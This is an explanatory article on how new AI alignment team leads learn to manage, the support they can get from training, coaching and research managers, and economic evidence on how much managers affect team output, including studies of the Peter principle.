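# Management training, coaching and research managers for new alignment team leads

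## What a new alignment team lead has to learn

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have alignment teams, as do some nonprofits and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Each team has a lead who is responsible for its direction and results, and usually for its people. Leads often get the job because they are good at research, but directing research takes different skills, and few experienced leads have time to teach them.

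New leads can get help from management training, coaching and, in some organizations, research managers. Management training is structured teaching of management skills, usually to a group and with a set curriculum. Coaching is a series of one-to-one conversations in which the client sets the goals and the coach helps them reflect and act. Research managers work alongside whoever directs the science and help with planning, accountability, communication and careers. Most of the strong evidence on whether such support works comes from outside AI safety, so conclusions about alignment leads depend heavily on how well that evidence transfers.

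### From running experiments to running a team

Neel Nanda joined Google DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs. A few months later the team's lead stepped down, and Nanda took over. In September 2025, when he led about eight people, he told 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, that he had not known whether he would be any good at the job. When researchers who spend their days on code and experiments become leads, they have to choose projects, hire, delegate, give feedback, handle conflict and protect other people's time.

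Choosing projects is probably the hardest of these to learn, and Nanda's account of how researchers improve suggests that slow feedback is the reason. Researchers find out within minutes or hours whether their code works, but they need days or weeks to find out whether they designed an experiment well, weeks or months to judge a direction, and months to know whether the whole project was a good idea. The ability to make such decisions well is called research taste. A new lead therefore moves from the work with the fastest feedback to the work with the slowest, and may be well into a second project before learning that the first was a mistake.

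Andrew Draganov had little time to prepare for hiring. He was a participant in LASR Labs, a research programme of the London organization Arcadia Impact, when Arcadia brought him in to help with a grant application. The application succeeded, his remit kept growing, and he ended up recruiting seven researchers at once. In Draganov and Robertson's *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (2026), he describes paying 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours on a research proposal, which the team graded anonymously. In total, this took roughly $10,000 and 200 hours of applicants' time. He thinks the work test and references alone would have measured research ability about as well as the whole process did, and that the interviews mostly checked fit. He also says he wasted a lot of time chasing leads of uneven value. The team was a few months old when he wrote, so it is too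 early to know whether he picked the right people.

Research habits get in the way of delegating. Outside DeepMind, Nanda supervises people at MATS, a programme that matches newcomers to AI safety with established researchers. About every six months he takes on eight of them, puts them into pairs, and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. He often does not read their code and hopes it isn't full of bugs. He spends the meetings on priorities and research taste, where his judgement helps most. This works only because he selects people who can work fairly well alone. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career guide from August 2026, describes good delegation as more hands-on, with the manager setting clear goals, staying involved throughout, giving feedback and holding people to account. A new lead has to find the right level of involvement between these two approaches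 for each person, and it will be different for a new graduate and a ten-year veteran.

Giving feedback is harder than it sounds. A former MATS research manager writes in *About my Job* that challenging people's plans does not come naturally and takes conscious effort. Too much support and too little criticism early in a project can lead a researcher to run inconclusive experiments.

Every team has conflicts. Two researchers may each expect to be first author on the same paper, or two projects may need the same engineer in the same week. Someone has to make a decision that leaves the people involved willing to work together afterwards. The MATS research managers in London practised for such situations by meeting weekly to discuss difficult cases with the names removed. This takes few resources, and any group of new leads could do the same.

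A new lead also has to learn to protect the team's time. Getting a safety technique into a company's product means persuading many other teams, which takes weeks. Nanda says that most of the people who make DeepMind's models safer never do this work. A few senior people deal with the rest of the company, and the researchers supply them with results. The lead goes to the meetings so that the team can keep doing research. DeepMind's safety group has also set up a small engineering team whose whole job is to speed up everyone else's research.

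### Lead, line manager, mentor and research manager

On a small team, one person may do all of this. Anthropic concluded that larger teams should divide the work. Its job advertisement *Team Manager, Interpretability* lists research, engineering, project management and people management as the four disciplines its interpretability teams need. Anthropic thought that leading in all four for long was too much for one person, so it pairs a technical lead with a team manager, who by default handles project and people management. It had also seen other splits work.

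This arrangement separates the team lead from the line manager, who is responsible for each person's goals, feedback, pay and career but might not set the research direction. A lead who works with a good line manager still needs research taste, a sense of priorities and the ability to explain the agenda. The line manager needs to be good at feedback, performance reviews, recruiting and smoothing relations within and between teams, and to know enough of the science to follow the arguments.

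Anthropic's job advertisements differ on how much science that is. For the *Team Manager* post, Anthropic required two years of management and treated a year of technical work as a bonus. For *Team Manager, Alignment RL* (2025), it asked for five years of technical experience and two years managing technical teams. For Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, it wanted a technical background and a record of leading highly technical teams, with a minimum of two to five years. None of the three posts is a natural first step for a researcher who has never managed anyone.

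A mentor is an experienced researcher who supervises the research of one or more fellows (participants in a research fellowship). Mentors need research taste and the ability to pass it on in very little time. They mostly do not need to know how to set pay or run a recruitment drive. Patience matters more than fame. Nanda warns that the best-known PhD supervisors are often the worst, because they are busy or because skill at research does not make someone a patient teacher. He advises anyone choosing a supervisor to ask the current students privately what they would change.

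The research manager works beside the mentor or lead and helps fellows or researchers with everything around the science. In its autumn 2026 job advertisement, *Research Manager*, MATS asked for two to five years' experience across some mix of project management, people management, research, policy and mentoring, plus listening skills and skill at removing obstacles. Deep technical knowledge was welcome but optional. *About my Job* divides fifteen imaginary skill points into six for people management, four for research supervision, three for project management and two for life coaching, and notes that colleagues divide theirs very differently.

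Job titles are a poor guide to what these posts involve. The AI Security Institute's *Research Manager* (2025) was in substance a line manager's post on its alignment team. The manager would look after complexity theorists, game theorists and machine-learning scientists while Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, led the research. The institute calls its team leads *Research Directors*, and they set a technical team's vision and keep its output and rigour high. The *Research Manager* at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) looks after the onboarding and development of staff researchers, so the post resembles the MATS role but serves permanent employees. Anyone comparing programmes or reading a study of "research managers" needs to check the duties first.

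### Why organizations want help for their leads

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety. Their main complaint was that too few senior people can supervise others. Money alone does not fix this, since each senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before quality drops. Organizations respond by hiring people who need hardly any supervision. They rely more on having worked with a candidate directly, or on a trusted colleague's recommendation, than on publications or interviews, because a hiring mistake is especially harmful to a team short of supervisors. Promising juniors don't get hired, so they are unlikely to become the supervisors the field lacks. Some larger organizations, by contrast, could have supervised more people but could not get the headcount.

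Simple arithmetic makes the complaint believable. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on the subject, projects that research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. Nanda, who enjoys supervising far more than most researchers do, takes on about sixteen a year. At his pace, the 2026 fellows would need 125 to 156 mentors, not counting the people needed to supervise new employees.

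The evidence on management posts is thinner and points to shortages in slightly different roles. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours cited two surveys, one of its own and one by a grantmaker, in which AI safety organizations struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts: chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, directors of operations, and senior programme or people managers. Of these, only the people managers do work like an alignment lead's. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), based on responses from 38 people who run AI safety organizations, also lists chiefs of staff among the hardest people to find, along with candidates who have policy experience, speak Mandarin, or combine European citizenship with knowledge of AI. It does not list research leads. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) does call research managers a substantial bottleneck, largely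 on the word of Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS.

All of this rests on employers' impressions. MATS describes its study as a synthesis of interview impressions rather than a quantitative study, and it chose the organizations based on its own view of the field. An employer who can't fill a post may be facing a real shortage, paying too little, or screening too strictly. The sources also rely on the same few people. Kidd briefed 80,000 Hours and gave direction and editorial help on Teichman's report, and Zurek warns that most of her review relies on him and on MATS. MATS trains researchers and employs research managers, so it has a stake in the answer. The impressions may still be right, but agreement among these five articles is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent ones would be.

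Zurek found no systematic data on whether the field is short of leaders. She suspects it is, and reasonably argues that a shortage would be hard to see from outside, because a researcher may take over out of duty when a leader leaves and nobody suitable applies. Job advertisements don't show these cases either, since a promotion like Nanda's is never posted on a job board. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyzed three years of the 80,000 Hours job board and found that leadership posts most often needed management paired with operations, strategy or policy, and that research skills counted for little. Those posts are probably for people who run organizations.

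On this evidence, people who can supervise alignment research are probably scarce. Management support may not produce more of them, because the skill that Teichman's interviewees found most essential and most elusive was research taste, which a course on delegation does not teach. Support could still help a good lead with research taste supervise more people well. How much this would help depends on the manager effect, the change in a team's results that is due to who manages it.

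AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing software with little human help, are shifting the lead's job towards judgement and review. Some teams at the leading AI companies told Teichman that their way of working had completely changed in three years, with agents now building whole features. Senior engineers got much more out of the agents than juniors did, because they could see when the code was badly designed and tell the agent what to fix. Juniors often accepted the code as it was, and somebody had to rewrite it later. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with research taste, strategic judgement, skill with people and the ability to direct AI systems. A lead therefore has more output to check and fewer routine tasks for training beginners. Researchers also need to delegate earlier in their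 careers, because directing agents already requires them to state a goal clearly and decide how much of the result to trust. The interviews are a year old, which is a long time in this field, and nobody has yet shown that skill at directing agents carries over to directing people.

### How to tell whether support works

Employers can say that their leads need help, but finding out whether a course or a coach provides it requires a comparison. Suppose forty new leads want coaching and the first twenty to sign up get it. If those twenty are better managers than the other twenty a year later, the coaching may have helped, or the keener leads may have been better all along. A randomized trial avoids this problem by drawing lots to decide which twenty get a coach now and which twenty wait. The two groups should then be alike on average in ambition, experience and everything else, so researchers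 can attribute a later difference to the coaching.

Say that team members then rate every lead out of 100, and the coached leads average 74 against 70 for those who waited. Whether four points is a lot depends on how much leads differ anyway. The standard deviation measures that spread. If it is 10, the effect size is

(74 − 70) / 10 = 0.4

which means that the average coached lead would score higher than about 66% of the uncoached ones, provided the ratings follow a bell curve. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes it possible to compare this trial with another that used a five-point scale.

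Chance can still produce a gap between the groups. With twenty leads in each group, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from about −0.2 to 1.0. The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. A trial this small could easily produce such a gap if coaching did nothing, and could also produce it if coaching worked very well. With two hundred leads in each group, the interval would shrink to about 0.2 to 0.6. There may not be four hundred new alignment team leads in the world, which is one reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

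A meta-analysis pools several trials and gives the more precise ones more weight. If three trials have 20, 80 and 200 participants and effect sizes of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the plain average is 0.33. Weighting by number of participants lowers it to about 0.19, because the smallest trial found the largest effect. Pooling does not fix flaws in the trials, and the pooled figure will be too high if trials that found no effect go unpublished.

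It matters just as much what a study measures. Donald Kirkpatrick, an American professor, set out four levels in the 1950s that evaluators of training still use. Take a two-day course on giving feedback:

- Reaction: the participants liked the course.
- Learning: they can now tell useful feedback from vague feedback in a written test.
- Behaviour: three months later they give more specific feedback at work.
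- Results: their teams abandon hopeless projects sooner.

Reaction is the easiest level to measure. In *Applications of the Kirkpatrick Model in Post-secondary Health Sciences Education*, a review of courses for health professionals, 30 studies (88%) measured it, and 27 of those relied on participants' own survey answers. Evaluations can also class a result at too high a level. *Five years' experience of an annual course on implementation science* counted participants' use of their new knowledge in research as a fourth-level result, though it looks more like behaviour. *Leadership Development Programs for Physicians* deals with part of the problem by splitting each level above reaction into subjective and objective evidence, which gives seven categories in all, and *Women's leadership development programmes and gender equality* uses a similar scale. For example, a lead's report of holding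 weekly one-to-ones is subjective evidence of behaviour, while their calendar is objective evidence and may well show something different.

### Which skills each kind of support targets

Some support teaches the lead a skill, and some takes over part of the lead's work. The second kind may help the team just as much, but it teaches the lead nothing. Advice from more senior leads is a form of teaching. The AI Security Institute, for example, promised the manager of its alignment team mentoring and coaching from the head of the workstream and from its research directors. Working as a research manager before leading a team also teaches skills. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* argues that about three months in such a post on a fellowship could help the research career of someone still looking for a first full-time job more than three months of their own research. Its author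 was already enthusiastic about the work, having done it for six groups and being interested in doing it permanently.

The entries below record what each kind of support aims at, whether or not it gets there.

| Kind of support | Skills it mainly targets | What it does for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Management training | Delegating, giving feedback, handling conflict, hiring | Teaches standard methods and offers practice |
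| Coaching | Whatever the client chooses, often delegation, difficult conversations and use of time | Helps the lead work through current problems |
| Advice from senior leads | Choosing projects, hiring researchers, dealing with the wider organization | Passes on research taste and local knowledge |
| A research manager alongside the lead | Planning, accountability, communication, career support | Takes over part of the work |
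| A separate line manager | Feedback, performance reviews, careers, recruiting, conflict | Takes over most of the people management |
| A period working as a research manager | One-to-one meetings, planning, giving feedback, spotting obstacles | Gives practice before the lead's job begins, usually without final say over the research |

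## How much a single manager changes a team's output

Economists have measured managers' effect on output mostly in workplaces that already track it. Managers one standard deviation better than average got about 5% more output per worker in a service company and about 10% more in an Italian government agency. The differences between managers in shops look larger. Other studies cover video games, a high-tech firm and public laboratories.

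### Separating the manager from the team

Comparing one manager's team with another's is a poor way to measure a manager's effect, because one manager may have better people. Economists instead track workers who change managers. Suppose Ana handles 10 cases an hour and Ben handles 8 under the same boss. They both move to a new boss, and Ana now handles 11 and Ben 9. Ana still handles two more than Ben, so that gap comes from differences between them, but the extra case each gained may come from the new boss. To check, economists look at the colleagues who stayed with the old boss. If they sped up in the same month, the cause was probably something that affected everyone, such as new software.

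With thousands of workers, economists do the same sum with a regression, a statistical method for estimating how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome:

output = worker effect + boss effect + time effect + remainder

qᵢₜ = aᵢ + bⱼ + cₜ + eᵢₜ

In this equation, qᵢₜ is the output of worker i in period t, aᵢ is what that worker usually produces, bⱼ is what boss j adds, cₜ is what the period adds for everyone, and eᵢₜ is whatever is left over. In the example, a is 10 for Ana and 8 for Ben, while b is 0 for the first boss and 1 for the second. The zero for the first boss is arbitrary, because moves between bosses show only how bosses differ, not what the team would produce without a boss.

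The method also works when managers move and teams stay put. Fenizia (2022), in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, followed managers who rotated between offices of INPS, Italy's social security agency. An office effect takes the place of the worker effect, and the logarithm turns the effects into approximate percentages:

ln(output per worker) = office effect + time effect + manager effect + remainder

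Managers are not assigned to offices at random, but this doesn't always bias the estimates. If the best managers tend to go to the best offices, the office effect already accounts for that. Bias arises when moves depend on the part of output that the model leaves unexplained. Fenizia considers three such cases: managers may go to offices that suit them unusually well, good managers may go to offices that are already improving or declining, or a new manager may arrive because of one bad quarter. In the last case, output would probably have recovered anyway, but the recovery would be attributed to the new manager.

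Her checks are fairly reassuring. Productivity was flat in the four quarters before a change of manager and jumped when the new one arrived. An office's past growth did not predict how good its next manager would be. Giving every pairing of manager and office its own effect hardly improved the fit: the adjusted R², a measure of how much variation the equation explains, rose from 0.762 to 0.764. So how well a manager suited a particular office can't explain much.

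A separate problem is that luck makes managers seem to differ more than they do, since a manager with a few good quarters in two offices may look brilliant by chance. Fenizia corrects for this statistically, as does *Managers and Productivity in Retail* (Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson, 2023), which also describes a second bias. Only managers who change stores help to separate the manager's effect from the store's, and a company is more likely to break up a pairing that does badly. Good managers in good stores therefore tend to stay, and the good managers who move come disproportionately from poor stores. This can make companies appear to send their best managers to their worst stores even if they don't.

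Manager moves unrelated to performance give cleaner evidence. The economist Minni studied sideways rotations of managers, which workers did not control, at a multinational with more than 200,000 workers and 30,000 managers. In *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) went further by randomly assigning managers to teams in a laboratory experiment.

### Bosses in routine work

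The best-measured case comes from *The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2015), which studied 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses at a large service company from 2006 to 2010. The company kept the details of the job confidential, but a computer timed every transaction, as in a call centre. Teams had about nine workers, who each completed roughly ten transactions an hour and changed boss three or four times a year. Replacing a boss at the 10th percentile with one at the 90th raised the team's output by about 12 transactions an hour, or 13%, slightly more than hiring a tenth worker would have.

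In the study by Lazear and colleagues, a boss one standard deviation better than average raises the whole team's output by 4.7 transactions an hour. Spread over nine people, that is about half a transaction each, or 5% of normal output. A worker one standard deviation better than average completes 1.3 more transactions an hour, so a worker's own ability makes more difference to that worker's output than the boss does. The boss matters because the effect reaches all nine people at once. Lazear and colleagues conclude that bosses vary far more than workers do, but they are comparing a boss's effect on a whole team with the output of a single worker.

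People often quote another figure from the same study, that the average boss is worth about 1.75 workers, but it depends on an assumption. The method measures bosses only against one another, so Lazear and colleagues had to pick a starting point. They assumed that a boss at the 10th percentile is worth as much as a worker at the 90th, about 12 transactions an hour. Adding the estimated gap between that boss and an average one gives 18 transactions an hour, or about 1.75 workers. If they had assumed that the weak boss contributes nothing, the average boss would be worth about 0.6 of a worker. The firm paid bosses 1.5 to 2 times as much as workers, which fits the higher figure but doesn't prove it.

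The evidence for differences between bosses is stronger. New recruits filled whatever places were open, so their first boss was nearly random. Lazear and colleagues rated the bosses using data on experienced workers only, then checked whether the ratings predicted the recruits' output. Each extra unit of estimated boss quality was associated with 0.72 to 0.8 units of extra output. Perfect prediction would have given 1, but measurement error alone would lower the figure.

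The managers Fenizia studied at INPS, Italy's social security agency, had much less freedom than most. They could hardly ever fire anyone, and hiring was frozen for the whole study period. INPS measures output by counting the claims an office processes and weighting each type by the time it should take. Across 494 offices and 851 managers between 2011 and 2017, a manager one standard deviation better than average raised output per worker by 10%. Differences between managers accounted for about 9% of the variance in productivity, a third as much as lasting differences between offices. A separate index of speed and errors showed no loss of quality.

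Metcalfe and colleagues found larger effects in two big retailers, one American and one British. Head office sets most management practices at both, so the estimates are closer to the manager's personal contribution. Across 3,584 managers and 2,773 stores, managers explained 25 to 35% of the variance in productivity. On average, replacing a manager at the 10th percentile with one at the 90th was like adding a fifth employee to a team of four. They suggest the effects were larger because shop managers have more scope to affect results, and because revenue reflects more of what a manager does than a count of transactions does. Both explanations are plausible, and the second means the studies can be compared only roughly.

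| Study | Workplace | Measure of output | Gain from replacing a 10th-percentile manager with a 90th-percentile one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazear and colleagues | Service company, teams of about nine | Transactions per hour | About 13% |
| Fenizia | Italian social security offices | Weighted claims per worker | Roughly 25–30%, if managers' effects follow a bell curve |
| Metcalfe and colleagues | Stores of two retailers | Productivity based on revenue | 22–82%, depending on the group of stores |

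These figures describe how much managers differ. A course or a coach has to change one manager, which might be much harder than picking a better one. Metcalfe and colleagues found a little evidence that managers do change. Those who had dealt with more disruptions before the pandemic kept their stores more productive during it, and the difference was greatest among managers who had started out weak. Neither more time in the job nor higher pay was associated with being a better manager.

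### Video games and public laboratories

Video games are a better comparison for research than benefit claims, because each game has to be original. Each has one or more designers, who come up with the idea and guide the team towards it, and one or more producers, who manage the schedule, the budget, the people and relations with the rest of the company. In *People and process, suits and innovators*, Mollick (2012) used data on 854 PC games, with combined revenue of over $4 billion, to estimate how much of the variation in revenue came from each role. He could separate the roles because people worked on several games in different combinations. He also allowed for team size, genre, release year, publisher, and whether the game was a sequel or used a licensed character or story.

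Producers explained 22.3% of the variation, companies 21.3% and designers 7.4%. The designers' share was only marginally significant. Mollick had given reasons to expect designers to explain more than producers, because creative ability varies so much between people.

Anthropic's interpretability teams divide the work in a similar way between a technical lead and a team manager, but these numbers don't show that the team manager is the more important appointment. A share of variation measures how much the people in a role differ, so even a vital role explains none of the variation if everyone in it is equally good. Game companies may choose designers so carefully that few are weak. Revenue also depends partly on publicity, which is one of the producer's jobs and has no close equivalent on an alignment team.

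Companies might also give their most promising games to their best producers. Mollick replies that designers usually propose the games, sometimes with producers, and that this determines much of the staffing. He also repeated the analysis using only people who had changed companies, because their new employers knew less about them, and the producers' share was 24.1%. This partly addresses the concern, although a producer with three hits surely takes that reputation to the next company.

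Studies of people who manage scientists are rarer. *Do Managers Matter?* (Choudhury, Khanna and Makridis, 2020) covers India's 42 public research and development laboratories between 1994 and 2006, when new heads arrived who shared the aims of a national research reform. Heads left at the end of a six-year contract or at age 60, whichever came first (*Lab Managers*, from the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous, 2024), so the timing had little to do with how well the laboratory was doing. The new heads raised patenting by 58% and licensing income from multinationals by 75%. Publications per scientist rose by 11% and citations per scientist by 22%.

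These are large effects on real research, but they come from changing the laboratories' goals. A head who wants patents can get some by telling scientists to file on work they would have done anyway. The 11% rise in publications is probably a better guide to how much more science the laboratories produced, and it is close to Fenizia's figure. Choudhury and colleagues measured the effect of a head's agreement with the chief executive's programme, not of skill at managing. An alignment team lead who believes in the organization's research agenda may therefore get more of it done.

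Choudhury also studied 1,315 employees at the Indian research centre of a large technology firm, where rigid personnel rules decided which manager each new graduate got. According to a summary by KNOMAD, a research partnership on migration, graduates whose managers had returned from working abroad filed disproportionately more US patents. There was some evidence that these managers passed on knowledge from headquarters. The near-random assignment makes the study's design strong, but the study covers only managers' experience abroad and its effect on patents.

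### How good managers get more from a team

The bosses in Lazear's study mainly taught and motivated workers. They mostly did not hire people or assign tasks, so the 5% per standard deviation has to come largely from teaching and motivation. Skills should last after a worker changes boss, while the effects of encouragement and pressure should fade. About 35% of a boss's effect remained six months after the change, and 26% after a year. The lasting part may come from teaching and the rest from motivation, but Lazear and colleagues had no direct evidence on either. The figures also measure only differences between bosses, so they would not capture teaching that every boss did equally well.

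If a good lead's effect on researchers lasts, an organization with few good leads needs each new researcher to work for one only once, preferably early on, but if it fades, researchers need a good lead all the time. *Managerial Quality and Productivity Dynamics* (Adhvaryu, Nyshadham and Tamayo) combined two years of daily production data from an Indian clothing manufacturer with a survey of its line managers. It found that managers' attention, autonomy and control affected how much workers learned from practice, and that the firm did not pay managers accordingly.

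Lazear and colleagues also estimated how much a boss's benefit to each worker shrinks as the team grows. Their estimate fell about halfway between a lecturer, who can add a student without taking time from the others, and a private tutor, who has to divide their time among students. By their formula, doubling a team's size cuts the benefit to each worker by about 19% and raises the total benefit by about 62%. Supervising research is probably closer to tutoring, which would fit the complaint from AI safety employers that quality drops when senior people take on too many juniors.

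Much of the gain in Italy seems to have come from matching people to tasks. By Fenizia's account, which relies partly on anecdote, better managers took prestigious and better-paid tasks away from senior staff and gave them to more productive juniors. Some of the older workers then retired, and the office kept up its output without them. So most of the 10% gain came from doing the same work with fewer people. An alignment lead who is short of researchers can't benefit that way, and this study isn't a good reason to expect 10% more research from the same eight people.

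Task assignment might still matter more in research than in claims processing, because researchers differ in what they are good at. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Middle Managers May Be the Most Important People in Your Company* reports that Mollick traces game producers' influence to project management. A producer decides who works on what and where the money goes, and a research lead does much the same.

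The best evidence from skilled work is about retention. Hoffman and Tadelis (2021), in *People Management Skills, Employee Attrition, and Manager Rewards*, used staff surveys at a large high-tech firm to score managers on how well they managed people. Employees of higher-scoring managers were much less likely to leave. A team that was unhappy for some other reason might both give its manager a low score and lose people, so Hoffman and Tadelis looked separately at new hires and at workers who switched managers, and found the same pattern. Higher-scoring managers did not consistently do better on most of the other outcomes. A technology company is the closest of these workplaces to an AI lab, so it is a little discouraging that good people management clearly kept staff there but did not clearly make them more productive.

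Retention also affects a team's output. In the firm Lazear studied, workers whose boss was one standard deviation better than average were 12% less likely to leave at any given time. Suppose that 15% of a team of eight leave each year, and that the team loses half a year of a researcher's output with each departure, while the post is empty and the replacement settles in. Cutting departures by 12% would then save about 0.07 researcher-years annually, less than 1% of the team's output. The gain would be much larger if the person who stayed was one of the few with good research taste.

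### The break-even point for a lead who gives up research

A researcher who becomes a lead does less research, and the rest of the team has to make up for it. Take a lead with eight people, about the size of Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind in 2025, who gives up half of their own research. If everyone is equally productive, the team loses half a researcher's output, and the other eight have to replace it:

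0.5 / 8 = 6.25%

More generally, the break-even gain is

g = f × r / n

where f is the share of research the lead gives up, r is the lead's output compared with a typical team member's, and n is the number of other people on the team. For a strong researcher, r is above 1. For a lead who gives up half, the required gains are:

| People on the team besides the lead | Lead as productive as a typical member | Twice as productive | Three times as productive |
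|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 8 | 6.25% | 12.5% | 18.75% |
| 12 | 4.2% | 8.3% | 12.5% |

In the firm Lazear studied, each worker produced about 6.5% more under a boss at the 90th percentile than under a median boss. At that rate, an average researcher with eight people gains roughly as much as they lose by being an excellent manager instead of an ordinary one, and a star researcher with four people always loses more than they gain.

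This is too pessimistic, because it uses an ordinary boss as the baseline. Without a lead, eight researchers might each spend part of the week on hiring, priorities and meetings, and none of the studies measured a team like that. If this work took each of them half a day a week, a lead who took over all of it would free 10% of their time, even without teaching them anything.

More often, the team needs a lead and the organization has to choose one. Suppose the strongest researcher produces twice as much as a typical colleague, and either could take the job. Promoting the strongest researcher loses the team an extra half a researcher's output each year. To make up for that, the strongest researcher would have to get about 6% more from the other eight than the colleague would, which is a large difference between two people who have never managed anyone.

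New leads also need time to learn. A lead who raises the others' output by 2% in the first year and 10% in the second adds 0.96 researcher-years over the two years but gives up 1.0, so the promotion produces a net gain only in the third year. Support that brought about the 10% increase six months earlier would be valuable.

A management course can easily be worth taking even if it raises a team's output very little. If it takes two weeks that the lead would otherwise have spent on research as productive as anyone else's, it has to raise the yearly output of eight people by about 0.5% to make up for the lost time, leaving fees aside. No feasible study of alignment leads could detect a gain that small, so it is hard to find out whether a course works.

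### Carrying the estimates over to research

Lazear and colleagues had 5.7 million worker-days of data, whereas an alignment team might publish four papers a year. Suppose a better lead would raise that by 10%, to 4.4. If papers arrive at random around the average, the yearly count has a standard deviation of about two, five times the difference. A study would need roughly 400 team-years under each lead to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Pooling many leads and estimating only how widely they vary would require less data on each one, but it would also require many leads who change teams, and the field has few teams.

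Papers are a poor measure of output anyway, because nobody can weight an interpretability result by the time it should take, as INPS can with a disability claim. Stopping a hopeless project in its second month helps a team greatly but adds nothing to its publication count, while splitting one finding into three papers raises the count. Hospitals pose a similar problem. Fenizia and Metcalfe both cite a study by Janke, Propper and Sadun, which found that the people running large British public hospitals made no measurable difference to performance. These managers may have little influence, or the performance index may combine too many results to detect it.

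It is harder to know which manager to credit when results are delayed. Fenizia left out only the quarter in which a manager changed, because an office responds almost at once to a new manager. If a research project takes a year from idea to paper and a lead stays for two years, about half of the papers that appear under that lead began under the previous one. The results of some of the lead's best choices will appear under the next lead.

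There is a good argument that the true effect is larger in research, because an alignment lead chooses the team's work and Lazear's bosses did not. If a lead picks a direction that turns out to be worthless, eight people can waste a year however well they work, which is more damage than a call-centre supervisor can do. On the other hand, researchers run much of their own work, which is an argument for a smaller effect. Lazear and colleagues think the boss is usually the most important person in a worker's day, but they name academia as an exception because academics have so much say over what they do. An experienced researcher with a clear agenda may need very little from a lead, while a new graduate may depend on one completely.

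For planning, it seems reasonable to assume that a lead one standard deviation better than average gets 5 to 10% more output from the team, though 2% or 20% would not be surprising. If the effect is larger than the figure from routine work, much of the difference would probably come from choosing better projects.

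## Promoting the best researcher: evidence on the Peter principle

If managers differ this much, it matters who gets the job, and alignment teams often give it to a strong researcher. Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull satirized this way of promoting people in *The Peter Principle* (1969), claiming that "in a hierarchy, every employee tends to rise to his level of incompetence". An employer keeps promoting people who do well until they reach a job they do badly, where they stay. Economists now use the name for a narrower claim, that firms promote people who excel in their current job over people who would make better managers.

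### Luck and different skills

A new lead can disappoint for a purely statistical reason. Lazear (2003), in *The Peter Principle*, treats a worker's performance as the sum of lasting ability, A, and a temporary part, ε, which may be luck or measurement error:

observed performance = A + ε

The employer sees only the sum of ability and luck, and promotes anyone above a cutoff. People who clear it tend to be both able and lucky, but on average their luck the next year will be ordinary. Lazear's extreme example is a firm that promotes everyone who tosses three heads in a row. One person in eight manages it, and seven out of eight of those fail when they try again. A researcher whose best paper came from a long shot that happened to work is a milder case of the same problem.

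This doesn't make the promotion a mistake, because an employer who knows that luck fades can require stronger performance before promoting someone. In one of Lazear's examples, a worker belongs in the harder job if their lasting ability is at least two standard deviations above average. If luck varies as much as ability does, about half of any exceptional performance is luck, so the firm should promote only people who perform about four standard deviations above average. If luck varies a tenth as much, a threshold just over two is enough. The employer can also watch people for longer before deciding, which averages out the luck but leaves good candidates in the wrong job in the meantime. Effort may also fall after a promotion, since someone who worked every evening to win the post has less reason to continue.

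The other explanation is that the new job needs different skills. Lazear shows that almost the same mathematics covers this case if ε stands for a talent specific to one job. A brilliant experimenter who becomes a lead then loses part of their advantage, however reliable it was. This problem needs a different remedy, because a longer research record helps to tell skill from luck but gives very little evidence of whether someone can delegate or handle a conflict.

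An example shows how much of the advantage might disappear. Suppose that an organization has 20 researchers and promotes the best one. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of 20 stands on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Let r be the correlation between research skill and management skill, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they rise in step. Then

expected management skill = r × 1.87

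If research skill and management skill have a correlation of 0.3, the best researcher of the 20 would be at roughly the 97th percentile in research but only the 71st in management. Their expected management skill would be 0.56 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.87 for the best manager of the 20.

| Correlation between research and management skill | Expected management skill of the best researcher, in standard deviations from the average | Chance that they are a below-average manager |
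|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.37 | about 65% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | about 28% |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | about 10% |

The 0.3 correlation between research and management skill is an assumption, and no one has measured it well for alignment researchers. Luck also affects research records, which further lowers the management skill we should expect from the person with the best record. If records correlate at 0.8 with real research skill, that person will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in research skill and 0.45 above it in management skill.

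At a correlation of 0.3, the best researcher is still likely to manage better than a colleague picked at random, but the team loses more research by making them the lead. To make up for that extra loss, someone who produces twice as much as the others has to get about 6% more out of eight colleagues than a typical lead would if leads give up half of their own research, and 12.5% more if they give up all of it. The best researcher's expected advantage as a manager is about 0.6 standard deviations, which adds between 3 and 6% to the team's output if each standard deviation is worth 5 to 10%. On people management alone, that gain doesn't quite make up for the lost research if they keep up half of their own work, and falls well short if they stop. The case for promoting them has to depend on something else, such as their judgement about research.

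### Promoting the top salesperson

*Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) tested the principle on sales workers. The data came from a company whose software calculates salespeople's pay, and covered 38,843 workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011, of whom 1,553 became managers. Most of the workers sold expensive products or services to other businesses. Sales is a convenient job to study because each person's output has a dollar figure and the manager's work is clearly different. Managers train people, set quotas and assign territories, and mostly leave the selling to their teams, which averaged about five people.

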